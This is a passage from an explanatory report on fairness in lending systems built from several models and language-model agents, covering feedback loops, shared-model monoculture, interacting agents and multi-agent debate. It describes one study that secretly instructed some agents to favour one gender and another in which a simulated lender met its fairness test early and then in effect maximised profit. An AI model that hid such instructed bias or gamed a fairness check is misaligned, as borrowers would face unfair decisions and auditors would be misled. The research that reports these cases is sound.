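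Ramadan and colleagues leave open whether the reuse would be lawful. They also point out that European firms must audit high-risk AI systems for bias, although data protection law generally discourages, and often forbids, collecting the sensitive data an audit needs. In their example, the team that checks for money laundering has data on nationality and birthplace, but the credit team, whose model produces the unequal credit lines, may have neither.

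### Decisions that change the next decision's data

Information flows one way in the money-laundering example, but it can also flow in a loop. Bower and colleagues call a mortgage a "looping pipeline" because the lender uses the applicant's credit score, which reflects earlier lending decisions that also used the score.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of feedback loop. In one, a loan changes the borrower's data, since repaying raises her score and defaulting lowers it. In another, a decision may change the outcome it was supposed to predict. If a lender charges Ana more because it expects her to default, the higher payments make default more likely, and a default would then seem to confirm the prediction. In a third, past approvals shape the training data, as described earlier.

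*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a simple version of the first loop. Scores run from 1 to 10. A borrower gains a point for repaying and loses a point for defaulting, while a rejected applicant keeps the same score. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) also leaves rejected applicants' scores unchanged.

1. If a person repays with probability *p*, approval gives her a chance *p* of gaining a point and a chance 1 − *p* of losing one.
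2. Her expected change is therefore *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1.
3. At *p* = 0.8 she can expect to gain 0.6 points, and at *p* = 0.4 to lose 0.2.

Lowering the cut-off for a disadvantaged group thus raises its average score only if the extra borrowers repay more than half the time. If a default lowered a score by two points instead of one, they would have to repay more than two-thirds of the time. Refusing them does not help either, because a good borrower whom every lender rejects stays at the same score.

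*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2019), by Liu and colleagues, studied one round of this process and showed that common fairness criteria do not, in general, improve a group's position over time. Google researchers extended the model to many rounds, as Srinivasan reported in *ML-fairness-gym* (2020). In their simulation, two groups start with different credit scores, and a bank sets the cut-offs for loans. One version of the bank maximises profit, and the other must also satisfy equal opportunity at every step.

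The equal-opportunity bank sometimes lent to people in the weaker group whom the profit-maximising bank would have refused. More of them defaulted, and the gap in credit scores ended up wider than under the profit-maximising bank. Yet the weaker group received many more loans. Srinivasan notes that either bank could count as better for that group, depending on whether we measure welfare by scores or by loans. The simulation also showed that equal opportunity at each step does not guarantee equal opportunity over the whole period, for the same reason as in the January and February example above.

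*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), a recent successor, also allows applicants to respond. It uses a public dataset on incomes to simulate 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with the men starting out wealthier. Borrowers who repay become wealthier, wealthier groups apply more often, and each approval encourages further applications from the same group. The lender learns its policy by trial and error, with a penalty for breaking a fairness rule.

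Under the equal-opportunity rule, the lender met its test early on. The penalty then shrank to almost nothing, after which the lender in effect maximised profit. Men later filed four times as many applications as women and got four times as many loans per person. The share of women receiving a loan in a given period peaked early at about 5% to 7% and later fell to 1.8%, while the share of men kept rising. The final wealth gap was 1,087 in the simulation's units, not clearly different from the 1,181 under a lender with no fairness rule. Across three versions of the equal-opportunity rule, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan.

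An equal-opportunity test covers only people who apply, so it cannot detect that women have stopped applying. When Palit and colleagues instead penalised the lender for the wealth gap, the gap shrank to 47 and nearly everyone got a loan at some point. Profit was about a third lower than without a fairness rule. Few lenders would accept this trade-off voluntarily, though Palit and colleagues call it modest.

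This result depends on the simulation's assumptions. Palit and colleagues chose how strongly an approval encourages later applications, and they kept each person's probability of default fixed however wealthy the person became. Under different assumptions, *Systemic Fairness* (2023) simulated repeated loan applications and found that the gap in approval rates between the two groups' good borrowers shrank over time, and was smaller with several lenders than with one. Repayment and default moved people's scores further apart, which made good borrowers easier to identify. None of these simulations measures a real market, but in all of them a lender could pass an equal-opportunity test at a given point whether the groups later converged or drifted apart.

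### When every lender refuses the same person

Competition can protect people from one lender's mistakes. If a bank wrongly refuses Ana a loan, she can apply to another, but this helps her only if the second bank doesn't make the same mistake. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many firms relying on the same or similar algorithms.

Kleinberg and Raghavan gave the best-known theoretical result in 2021. As *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises it, welfare can fall when many firms adopt the same algorithm, even one better than any alternative they have, because their errors then coincide. A hypothetical market with three lenders illustrates how a better model can leave more people without credit.

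| | Three models with independent errors | One shared, more accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers whom each lender wrongly refuses | 10% | 6% |
| Good borrowers whom all three refuse | 0.1% | 6% |
| Number in every 10,000 good borrowers | 10 | 600 |

Each lender has cut its error rate by two-fifths and would report the new model as an improvement. A good borrower who tries all three is nevertheless sixty times as likely to end up with nothing. (Real models are rarely independent, so the true contrast would be smaller.)

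*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) proposes a way to look for this, which can be pictured as a table with a row for each person, a column for each model, and a mark wherever the model got that person wrong. A component test counts the marks in one column. The concern is people whose whole row is marked, which the paper calls systemic failure. Inaccurate models will produce some full rows by chance, so *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) divides the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate that independent errors would produce. In the shared-model example above, 6% of good borrowers get three refusals. Independent errors at the same 6% rate would leave about 0.02% with three refusals, so the observed rate is nearly 280 times as high. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), whose examples include loan approvals across several banks,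 also proposes judging models by the chance that they all fail the same person.

The largest measurement of repeated rejection comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used one vendor, pymetrics, which had applicants play short online games and recommended some applicants based on how they played. Those it did not recommend were unlikely to get any human attention.

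Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. On average, a position rejected 42% of its applicants. If the decisions had been independent, that average would imply that about 3% of the people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline, based on each position's rejection rate, and the observed rates were significantly above it for every number of applications.

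There are two likely reasons. Employers at different companies shared 42 of the models, but few people applied to two employers that used the same one. More often, different models used the same data. The vendor stored each person's game results and reused them for any application within the next 330 days, so one bad performance could count against someone at several employers.

How much of this the vendor caused is less certain. The study doesn't identify which rejections were mistakes, and people who lack the relevant abilities would often be rejected even by accurate and entirely separate evaluations. Bommasani and colleagues compare their data with an experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, where repeated rejection was no more common than chance predicts. But the experimenters had designed those applications to be about equally appealing, so one would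 expect little clustering of rejections whatever method the employers used.

A second analysis partly answers this objection. Bommasani and colleagues had the vendor score 939 of the applicants with 495 of its models. Each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models, so none was unsuitable for everything. The researchers then simulated people applying to more positions, but only ones related to those they had actually chosen. A person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

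The same study shows that an end-to-end test can also hide a component's failure. Across all positions, the vendor recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But in about 11% of positions, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. These positions received a quarter of all applications by Black applicants. The overall ratio was higher because favourable and unfavourable models partly cancelled each other out.

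These figures do not transfer directly to lending. Lenders that buy the same credit score often choose different cut-offs, so one bank may refuse a person with a middling score while another accepts them at a higher price. The harm from a shared error is then the higher price, and only people with the lowest scores are refused everywhere. Lenders can also make the same mistakes without sharing a model. If two hundred banks each built their own score and all of them deducted points for a thin file, Ana would face the same obstacle at every bank. Replacing the common vendor would not help her, because her file would still be thin and the banks would still be wary of thin files.

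Some philosophers and computer scientists think the worry about monoculture is overstated. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that an analogy with farming, where planting a single crop raises the risk of total crop failure, isn't enough to show that a single algorithm is bad. The paper, which is mainly about hiring, expresses doubt that monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion at all. It compares a single algorithm with many algorithms, but human judgment is a relevant alternative too. Loan officers who shared a prejudice could also refuse the same people everywhere. The three-lender table supports part of this criticism, because its contrast depends entirely on the errors being independent, not on the number of models. Requiring each bank to use a different model might therefore achieve very little if all the models were trained on the same data.

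### When models react to one another

Correlation can come from feedback as well as from shared errors. One model's output changes what the next model does, which then affects the first. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) studies this feedback in AI agents, which take actions as well as make predictions. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, though the views are their own. They argue that when agents respond to each other, the total harm is a fixed point rather than a sum. A fixed point is a set of values that are all consistent with one another, so none of them changes further.

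Suppose two lenders automatically adjust their customers' credit limits, and many people are customers of both. Lender A has its own reason to cut limits by $10 million in total, while lender B has no reason of its own to cut any. When A cuts the limits of shared customers, they are using a larger share of their available credit, so their credit scores drop and B's system cuts their limits too. Assume that each lender responds to the other's cuts by cutting half as much.

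1. A cuts $10 million for its own reasons.
2. B responds with a cut of $5 million.
3. A responds to B with another $2.5 million, B follows with $1.25 million, and the steps go on shrinking.
4. A ends up having cut $13.3 million and B $6.7 million.

Only these two figures are consistent with each other, since 13.3 is 10 plus half of 6.7, and 6.7 is half of 13.3. Each acting alone, the lenders would have cut a total of $10 million, but customers have lost $20 million. A test of B's system that held A's behaviour constant would have shown no cuts.

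In the general version, each agent's harm consists of its own harm plus a fraction λ of the average harm of the others. Taking the average over all agents, the result is:

average harm = average harm without any reactions ÷ (1 − λ)

The harm is twice as large when λ is 0.5 and ten times as large when λ is 0.9. The formula no longer applies at λ = 1, because the reactions never die away.

Nagaraj and Lee focus mainly on bad years. Suppose each agent causes an average harm of 0.15 in ordinary conditions, and a shared fault, such as a bad update to a model they all use, has a 3% chance of adding 1. The expected harm per agent is then 0.18. In the worst 5% of cases, the shared fault is present three-fifths of the time, so the average harm is 0.15 + 0.6, or 0.75. Adding more agents doesn't reduce this figure, because the fault hits all of them at once. If the agents also respond to one another,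 the average harm in these cases rises to 1.071 at λ = 0.3 and 1.875 at λ = 0.6. Their simulations came within about 1% of these values.

A constant λ makes an existing shared shock worse but doesn't create one. If there is no shared fault and there are many agents, their individual errors average out, and the reactions only raise the ordinary level of harm. This changes if agents rely on one another more in a crisis. Nagaraj and Lee show that when λ rises from 0.1 in normal times to 0.6 under stress, harm averages 0.292 in the worst 5% of cases, against 0.173 overall, even if no two agents share a model. Separating the agents into groups that face independent conditions would remove this risk, but only slowly, and a market-wide crisis is hard to divide this way. Because the risk doesn't depend on shared models, giving every lender a different one would not remove it.

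They describe the rise in λ as an untested conjecture. The nearest evidence they cite is a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee, in which language models traded in a simulated market. The models followed their own private information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for human professionals, so they were less inclined to follow the crowd. When the experimenters told them to maximise profit, they began to follow the crowd in some cases where this was profitable. This suggests that λ depends partly on the instructions a firm gives its models. All the parameters in the theory are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for real lenders.

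Nagaraj and Lee apply the theory beyond financial losses, to agents that write software or sort patients by urgency. The same arithmetic could work for fairness. Suppose that each of two lenders, acting alone, would cut limits for 4 percentage points more of group B's customers than of group A's. If each also adds half of the other's gap to its own, both end up with a gap of 8 points, because 8 is 4 plus half of 8. An auditor who tested either lender while holding the other's behaviour fixed would report a gap of 4 points. The calculation holds only while the reactions stay proportional, and someone would have to measure λ before relying on it.

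## Is a group of language-model agents as fair as its members?

Agents that react to one another can belong to the same firm. For example, a bank can have several language-model agents decide one case together. A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to work through a task and act on the result. The agents can debate the decision, with each one giving an answer with reasons, reading the others' answers and revising its own until they agree or a fixed rule picks the answer.

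The members' faults could cancel out if the faults are unrelated, but not if the members share a fault or tend to copy one another.

### Twenty groups and two public datasets

Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) tested this on financial data in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*. Most of the team works at Visa's Featurespace Innovation Lab. They formed groups of agents using ten models from five providers. Twelve groups predicted whether people in a public income dataset earn more than $50,000 a year, and eight predicted whether customers in public records from a German bank are high credit risks. Most groups had three members, each running a different model, although the appendix lists three income groups with four or five.

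The protected attribute was gender, and the prompts stated it. US law prohibits lenders from basing credit decisions on gender, and a lender would probably leave it out of the prompts, so the test was harsher than real use in this respect.

The team tried two discussion formats. In "Memory", the agents read everything the others had said so far and suggested refinements. In "Collective Refinement", each agent wrote a draft alone and then revised it after reading the other drafts. The discussion stopped once all the agents agreed, which almost always happened within the five-round limit. If they still disagreed after five rounds, the last agent's answer counted.

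The main measure was the accuracy gap, the difference between the share of men and the share of women whom a model classifies correctly. The results varied, as four of the income groups show.

| Members | Members' gaps | Group's gap, Memory | Group's gap, Collective Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
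| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.109, 0.158, 0.108 | 0.158 | 0.136 |

In both formats, the first group was less fair than all its members, and the second was fairer than all its members. The last two groups differ by only one member, but under Memory one group matched its fairest member and the other matched its least fair member.

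The appendix gives 37 such results across both datasets. The group's gap was below every member's in 11 of them, above every member's in 3, and within the members' range in the other 23. Madigan and colleagues also calculated the relative change from each member's gap to its group's gap. The median change was a small reduction, 2.9% on the income data and 8.3% on the German data, but some increases were large. On the income data, the gap grew by at least 38% in the worst 5% of comparisons and more than doubled in the worst 1%.

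### How much of this could be chance?

Madigan and colleagues suggest that the groups may show "genuinely collective behaviors". The samples are small for that claim, as a rough calculation for the income data shows.

1. The team evaluated each group on 488 people. If two-thirds of them were men, that is about 325 men and 163 women.
2. The models were right about 80% of the time, so the standard error of one accuracy gap is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 325 + 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 163), or about 0.04.
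3. A measured gap of 0.11 is therefore compatible with a true gap anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.19.

The German data had 763 cases, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.035 if the models were right about 70% of the time.

Comparing a group with its own members is more precise than this, because they all judged the same people. If the sample contains many women whose income is hard to guess, this affects the group and the member alike, so the effect mostly cancels out. The precision depends on how often their answers differ. If they differ for 10% of people, the standard error of the change in the gap is about 0.03. The first group's largest rise was 0.028, from 0.108 to 0.136, which would reach two standard errors only if the group and the member disagreed about roughly 2% of people or fewer.

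The appendix gives one number per setup, without confidence intervals or repeated runs. Since a language model can answer the same question differently each time, a second run might have changed whether some groups appeared more or less fair than their members.

The long tail of increases is also partly a result of the arithmetic. On the German data, GPT-4o mini had a gap of only 0.006, and one of its groups had a gap of 0.044. That is an increase of more than 600%, but in absolute terms it is 0.038, about the standard error of a single gap. The gap more than doubled in 9 of the 48 German comparisons, and in all nine the member had started below 0.02. (The paper's summary puts the 95th percentile for the German data at +0.45, which can't be right if 9 of 48 comparisons are above +1.)

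The result also depends on the measure. Under Memory, the group with the high accuracy gap of 0.133 had an equal opportunity gap of only 0.003 among people who earn more than $50,000. Its members' equal opportunity gaps ranged from 0.069 to 0.151, so debate removed nearly all the unfairness by this measure. For the German data, a lender would care most about how often the models wrongly label good customers as high risk. The group's gap between men and women on this measure was larger than every member's in 4 of the 16 results and smaller than every member's in 5, so debate did not clearly help or hurt.

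The members' scores do not predict the group's score well enough to replace a test of the group. The members' scores don't predict the differences if those are real, and are too imprecise to rely on if the differences are noise. Madigan and colleagues are right that a bank should evaluate the group as a unit, although US guidance on model risk currently excludes agentic AI. The test would have to be larger than theirs, because cutting the standard error from 0.04 to 0.01 takes sixteen times as many people, or about 7,800. The income dataset has nearly 49,000, but each simulation with 488 people already took about 2,000 model calls.

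A later paper, *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), shows how easily researchers can mistake noise for unfairness. The researchers gave four models invented hiring, lending and medical cases, changing only a name that hints at race and gender. In an early draft, they compared the spread of scores across six kinds of name with the difference between two runs on an identical case. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they mistook for a substantial disparity.

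For normally distributed noise, the gap between the highest and lowest of six random numbers is on average about 2.25 times the gap between two. If two runs on the same loan file typically differ by 4 points, six versions of the file will span about 9 points even when the names have no effect. After correcting for this, a consistent effect of names remained in four of the hiring setups and in none of the lending ones. The benchmark's "panel" condition is not a real debate, however, because one model plays all the roles in a single call.

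### How a preference spreads through a discussion

A group probably behaves differently from its members. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found in *When Identity Skews Debate* that agents uncritically adopt a peer's view far more often than they stubbornly stick to their own. If many members start with the same slight preference, each round of copying can strengthen it.

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes this with a formula from physics, originally developed for magnets. Suppose that agents choose between options A and B. The group's lean runs from −1, when everyone picks B, to +1, when everyone picks A. In simplified form:

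next lean = tanh[(conformity × current lean + own bias) ÷ randomness]

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and +1. Randomness corresponds to a model's "temperature", a setting that controls how much its answers vary. The table shows a group that starts with no lean and has a conformity of 1 and a slight bias of 0.1 towards A.

| Round | Share choosing A, randomness 0.5 | Share choosing A, randomness 2 |
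|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 2 | 77% | 54% |
| 3 | 93% | 54% |
| 4 | 98% | 55% |
| 5 | 99% | 55% |

The tipping point is where conformity equals randomness. When conformity is stronger, even a tiny bias can grow into near-unanimity. In groups of three to ten agents, the change is more gradual.

Okawa saw the same pattern when ten copies of GPT-4.1 nano built share portfolios. At low temperatures, a modest initial preference for US companies became a consensus within one or two rounds, and returns were lower. US companies are not a protected group, so this is evidence about how a preference spreads, not about discrimination. A bank that wants the same file to get the same answer every time would lower the temperature, but Okawa's result suggests that this is also where a shared preference spreads fastest. Mixing different models weakened the consensus in Okawa's experiments, but Madigan's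 groups were already mixed, and a few of them still had larger gaps than any of their members.

Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, found that preferences can also grow when agents work one after another. Each agent in a chain of four read the earlier agents' reasoning and divided its preference among three people of different ages, genders and races. The division became more lopsided along the chain in all eight models tested, all older ones such as GPT-4o. This is weaker evidence of unfairness than it seems, because an agent that becomes surer that one person has the strongest case may be right, and lopsided choices harm a demographic group only if its members keep losing. However, Li and colleagues also report that the systems tended to favour younger people, women and Black people.

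### When every member has the same bias

A medical experiment avoids two weaknesses of the Visa study because it repeated every run and changed only the stated race in each case. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had groups of five agents rate the urgency of 120 real emergency cases from 1 to 5. All five agents in a group ran the same model. The experiment covered five model families and four discussion layouts, which differed in whose answers each agent could read.

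When the agents answered alone, every model family treated Black patients as slightly more urgent than otherwise identical white patients. The groups kept this bias in all 20 setups. Of the 60 runs, 57 showed a gap in this direction and 3 showed no gap. The gap was small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of an urgency level on average. Groups had a wider gap than their members did alone in 12 setups, a narrower one in 7 and the same gap in 1. The layout that widened the gap the most varied by model, so no layout was reliably safe.

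One case shows how discussion can remove disagreement without removing bias. Three of the five agents rated the Black version of the patient a full level more urgent than the white version, while the other two rated both versions the same. After one round of discussion, those two joined the majority. No agent ever saw both versions, so none could have noticed the difference.

An accuracy test would also have missed it, because the agent groups' average error differed between Black and white patients by no more than about 0.04 of a level in any setup. Likewise, a group of agents could treat men and women differently and still have an accuracy gap of zero in the Visa study, as long as it was wrong equally often about both.

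Wang and colleagues then tried to fix the bias at the last step, where the system combines the five answers. Telling the model at this step to be fair, or deleting every mention of race from its input, changed the gap by at most about 0.02. The members' urgency scores already carried the bias, much as the money-laundering score carried information about birthplace into the credit model. Asking each agent to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 setups.

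Hiding race from every agent from the start necessarily closed the gap, with little change in accuracy. This supports a bank removing protected attributes before the first agent reads the file, though other details may still indicate them.

Wang's groups started with whatever bias the models had. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead introduced a bias by secretly instructing some agents to favour female or male students when predicting who would pass a course. They measured how far the predicted failure rates for female and male students moved apart in the intended direction. The system had three agents, one to explain patterns in the data, one to make predictions and one to act as judge. It also had a conventional statistical model, and the judge decided only when this model disagreed with the predicting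 agent.

| Model | Sum of the three effects when one agent at a time has the bias | Effect when all three have it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.194 | 0.143 |

These figures measure a bias towards female students in a mathematics dataset. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the combined effect can exceed the sum of the separate effects. It clearly does for Gemini 3, but for three of the five models the combined effect was smaller than the sum, and for GPT-5.4 the difference is within the margin of error. A bank could not assume either pattern without testing its own models.

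The finding about the conventional model is more useful for lenders, because most already have a scorecard. When only the predicting agent had the planted bias, the effect of that bias was on average 74% smaller than in a system without the conventional model and the judge. This protection weakened when the judge had the same bias, because the judge settles every disagreement.

### When each agent answers part of the question

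In all these experiments, the agents worked on the same question. A bank may instead give each agent a different part of a question and combine the answers. Suppose one agent puts the chance that a borrower repays a loan on schedule at 0.7, another puts early repayment at 0.3, and a third puts default at 0.2. Each estimate is a valid probability and could pass a check of that agent alone. But the three estimates add up to 1.2, when they should add up to 1 because exactly one of these outcomes will happen.

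Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, proved that when each agent answers its own questions and the system simply collects the answers, consistent agents guarantee a consistent system if and only if no constraint ties their answers together. If there is such a constraint, at least one combination of individually valid answers breaks it, and checking each agent alone cannot rule that combination out.

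The guarantee holds again if every agent estimates all three outcomes and the system averages the results. Estimates of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 from one agent and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from another average to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, which still add up to 1. The drawback is that three agents must answer nine questions in total instead of three.

The theorem proves only that inconsistent combinations exist, so Kotawala also measured how common they are. On 1,876 sets of linked forecasting questions, a mix of four mid-sized models gave inconsistent answers in 33% to 94% of sets, depending on the type of link. The rate was highest for questions like the loan example, where exactly one outcome can happen. A mix of more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, was inconsistent in 98% of such sets, although the average size of the error was 39% smaller.

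Showing the agents the constraint and one another's answers reduced the error but did not eliminate it. The bank can eliminate it with simple arithmetic. In the loan example, it can subtract a third of the excess 0.2 from each estimate, which gives about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.13. This requires someone to have written the constraint down first, and the constraint was given in Kotawala's tests.

Consistent probabilities can still be unfair, and the theorem does not cover fairness. But fairness, like consistency, can depend on the agents' combined decisions. If one agent reviews applications from branches and another reviews online applications, each can satisfy equal opportunity while the bank as a whole does not, just as the January and February approvals together had a gap that neither month had alone. Neither agent could find this gap in its own cases, because it comes from how the two groups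 of applicants are divided between the agents.

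## What could it mean to call a system of models responsible?

If acceptable models can form an unacceptable system, a bank that calls its lending system responsible must mean more than that every model passed its test. The claim could mean at least four things.

| Name | A system of models is responsible if... |
|---|---|
| Component definition | every component passes its own test |
| Outcome definition | the final outcomes for customers are acceptable |
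| Contract definition | each component works acceptably with every later use that a stated policy permits |
| Institutional definition | the firm can foresee, explain and correct what the system does |

The component, outcome and contract definitions are about whether the system is acceptable. The institutional definition also covers part of being answerable. (Who deserves the blame for a harm is a separate matter.)

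### Every component passes its own test

This is closest to what banks do now, but passing every test isn't sufficient for the whole system to be responsible. Three stages, each with a pass-rate ratio above 0.8, formed a pipeline with a ratio of 0.77. Passing every test isn't necessary either, as the adjusted help model for Ben and Carla showed. Dwork and Ilvento concluded that a firm that tests components without understanding the whole system can't safely call the system fair or unfair.

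For language models, it is also unclear what counts as the component. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four mid-sized open-weight models followed banking conduct rules. Each model ran in five set-ups, which differed only in how information and control flowed around it. A single model's compliance varied by up to 11.5 points between set-ups. The model that ranked first when the set-up included a reviewer ranked last when it had to search for the bank's policy. This change in ranking is only suggestive, because one of the four models showed no detectable effect and the test of whether set-ups affect some models more than others fell just short of statistical significance. Still, a bank that tests a model in one set-up and deploys it in another has little reason to trust the test result.

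### The final outcomes are acceptable

An end-to-end test would catch the pipeline whose ratio is 0.77. But somebody has to decide which outcome matters, and the verdict can depend on that choice. The first two rows below use that pipeline's figures. The third assumes that everyone left without an affordable loan applies to a second lender, which gives affordable loans to half of those applicants in each group.

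| Outcome counted, per 10,000 applicants | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 5,880 | 4,888 | 0.83 |
| An affordable loan from this lender | 4,704 | 3,617 | 0.77 |
| An affordable loan from either lender | 7,352 | 6,809 | 0.93 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the lender passes when judged on approvals but fails when judged on affordable loans. It can pass again if loans from any lender count, depending on whom the second lender approves. If the second lender uses the same models and turns away the same people, the ratio stays at 0.77, below the threshold.

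Dwork and Ilvento discuss the same choice for university admissions. A place is of little use to a student who can't afford to take it up, and most students need only one. The outcome that matters is therefore admission with enough financial aid from at least one university. They list credit and home loans among the things that people mainly need to get once. For Ana, the equivalent is approval at a price she can afford, from any lender. This is probably the best description of what matters to her, but no single bank can observe or control it. Combining the two conditions also raises a measurement problem, because applicants who are similarly likely to repay may differ in what they can afford. Someone must decide which similarity counts for the combined result.

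The starting point matters too. Dwork and colleagues describe two job candidates, Alice and Bob, who are so similar that their results should differ by no more than, say, 0.1. They have the same chance of an offer, and every offer letter states the chance of promotion after one year.

1. Suppose that each has a 10% chance of an offer. Alice's letter would promise a 90% chance of promotion, and Bob's only 10%.
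2. Measured from the start, their chances of being hired and promoted are 9% and 1%. The gap is 0.08, which is within the limit.
3. Measured among people with an offer, the gap is 0.8, eight times the limit.

A lender could produce the same pattern by inviting two similar people with equal probability and later raising only one customer's credit limit.

Dwork and colleagues suggest measuring fairness from the start when the stages follow one another closely, such as interviews straight after CV screening. By that reasoning, a lender should judge approval and pricing together, from the application onwards, and judge later credit limit increases among existing customers. Judging after selection is stricter, because if the selection is fair and the results are fair among those selected, the pipeline is also fair from the start, up to a constant factor.

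Averages can hide a further difference. Danielle's offer always comes with a 70% chance of promotion. Charlie is equally qualified, but his offer guarantees promotion seven times out of ten and rules it out the other three. Their average chances are equal, but only Charlie learns from his offer whether he will be promoted. A borrower might also care about this, because she can look for another lender if she knows her rate will rise. To detect such differences, Dwork and colleagues compare the whole spread of results. They had to devise a new measure for this, because a standard one treats a steady 70% and an even mix of 69% and 71% as completely different.

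Even after making all these choices, a bank faces the drawbacks that Dwork and colleagues saw in judging only the whole pipeline. No team can learn from the result what to change, and the result no longer holds once a team changes something. If the bank took the outcome definition literally, it would have to redesign the whole pipeline as one block whenever the pricing team responded to the market.

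### Each component works with every permitted use

A written agreement between stages can avoid this, such as the stated policy that Dwork and colleagues use to guarantee a fair pipeline. A lender's policy might require that two customers with the same finances get rates within half a percentage point of each other, whichever campaign they came from. The marketing team can then plan its campaigns without seeing the pricing model, and the pricing team can replace its model without asking marketing.

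The guarantee still holds if the policy overstates how unequally the pricing team might treat people, but marketing then has less freedom. Dwork and colleagues built fair selection methods for two broad kinds of policy. One kind requires that replacing one member of a batch with a similar person barely changes the results. The other requires the later stage to consider only the mix of qualifications in the batch, not who holds them. Some policies allow no fair way of selecting people. The policy also rules out changing the method after seeing who was selected, such as switching to equal bonuses because the company dislikes the person who was due the largest one.

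The guarantee covers two stages and assumes, for simplicity, that the same differences between people matter at both. A fraud screen followed by a credit decision doesn't fit this assumption, because the two stages assess different things.

Someone also has to write a policy that others can check. Ramadan and colleagues give a bad example, which requires a loan system to treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". This wording doesn't specify whether fairness concerns approvals or errors, and read literally, it would stop the lender from considering income. They argue that a usable requirement should specify whom it protects, which characteristics should not normally count, which data the firm may use even if the results are unequal, and which measure of fairness applies.

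A contract can cover more than fairness. *RAIDS* (2026), a proposal for data systems in general, would have each component pass on its output along with how well the evidence supports it, what constraints apply, and whether it is fit to act on. If the evidence is weak, the case could go to a person. Ana's score might then arrive marked as uncertain, and the bank would review her file instead of deducting points because it is thin. The money-laundering score could come with a ban on using it to set credit lines.

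These labels work only if the next team has to obey them. Black and colleagues found in interviews that fair lending staff advised while the business side decided. A policy that the business side can overrule gives customers little protection. To enforce it, someone would need the authority to stop a team from launching a model that breaks the policy.

### A debt that no model counts as a failure

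The examples so far compare how a system treats different people, but a system can also harm people while treating them all alike. In a hypothetical case, Maya has a job, a good payment record and little money to spare, and her bank uses three models.

| Model | Its goal | What happens to Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Find people likely to borrow | She gets an offer because she has carried card balances before |
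| Underwriting | Approve people who will pay interest for years without defaulting | She gets a card and borrows £3,000 at 19% a year |
| Collections | Maximise repayment after a missed payment | She misses one month, and the bank chooses the plan that brings in the most money, which puts her back on minimum payments |

Each model meets its goal. Maya pays the minimum, which starts at £74 a month and falls as her balance falls. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK lenders treat customers, used this same loan as an example in 2017. It calculated that, with no further spending, someone making only minimum payments would typically take 27 years and 7 months to clear the debt and would pay £4,192 in interest.

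The FCA's *Credit card market study* calls a debt persistent if, over 18 months, the customer pays more in interest, fees and charges than in principal. A minimum payment of one month's interest plus 1% of the balance matches the starting figure of £74. If we ignore the missed month, the result is easy to calculate.

1. A rate of 19% a year is about 1.46% a month, so the first payment consists of £44 in interest and £30 of principal.
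2. The balance falls by 1% a month. After 18 months, Maya has repaid about £500 and still owes £2,500.
3. Over the same period she has paid about £725 in interest, so her debt is persistent.

With this formula, the minimum payment covers more interest than principal whenever the monthly rate is above 1%, or about 12.7% a year. Average card rates are far higher, at 22% in the UK (StepChange, *Credit cards, financial difficulty and persistent debt*, 2026) and 25.2% for general-purpose cards in the US in 2024 (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, CFPB, 2025). A bank that sets the minimum this way can therefore predict that anyone who pays only the minimum will be in persistent debt.

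Under the component definition, nothing is wrong here. An end-to-end fairness test may not reveal a problem either, because the bank could be approving and trapping equal shares of every group. Under the outcome definition, the verdict depends on when the bank checks. Maya's loan counts as a success on the day of approval, because she can afford the first payment, but as a failure eighteen months later. A contract would help only if someone had thought to include a suitable term, such as one barring underwriting from approving a loan that the customer can't clear within five years.

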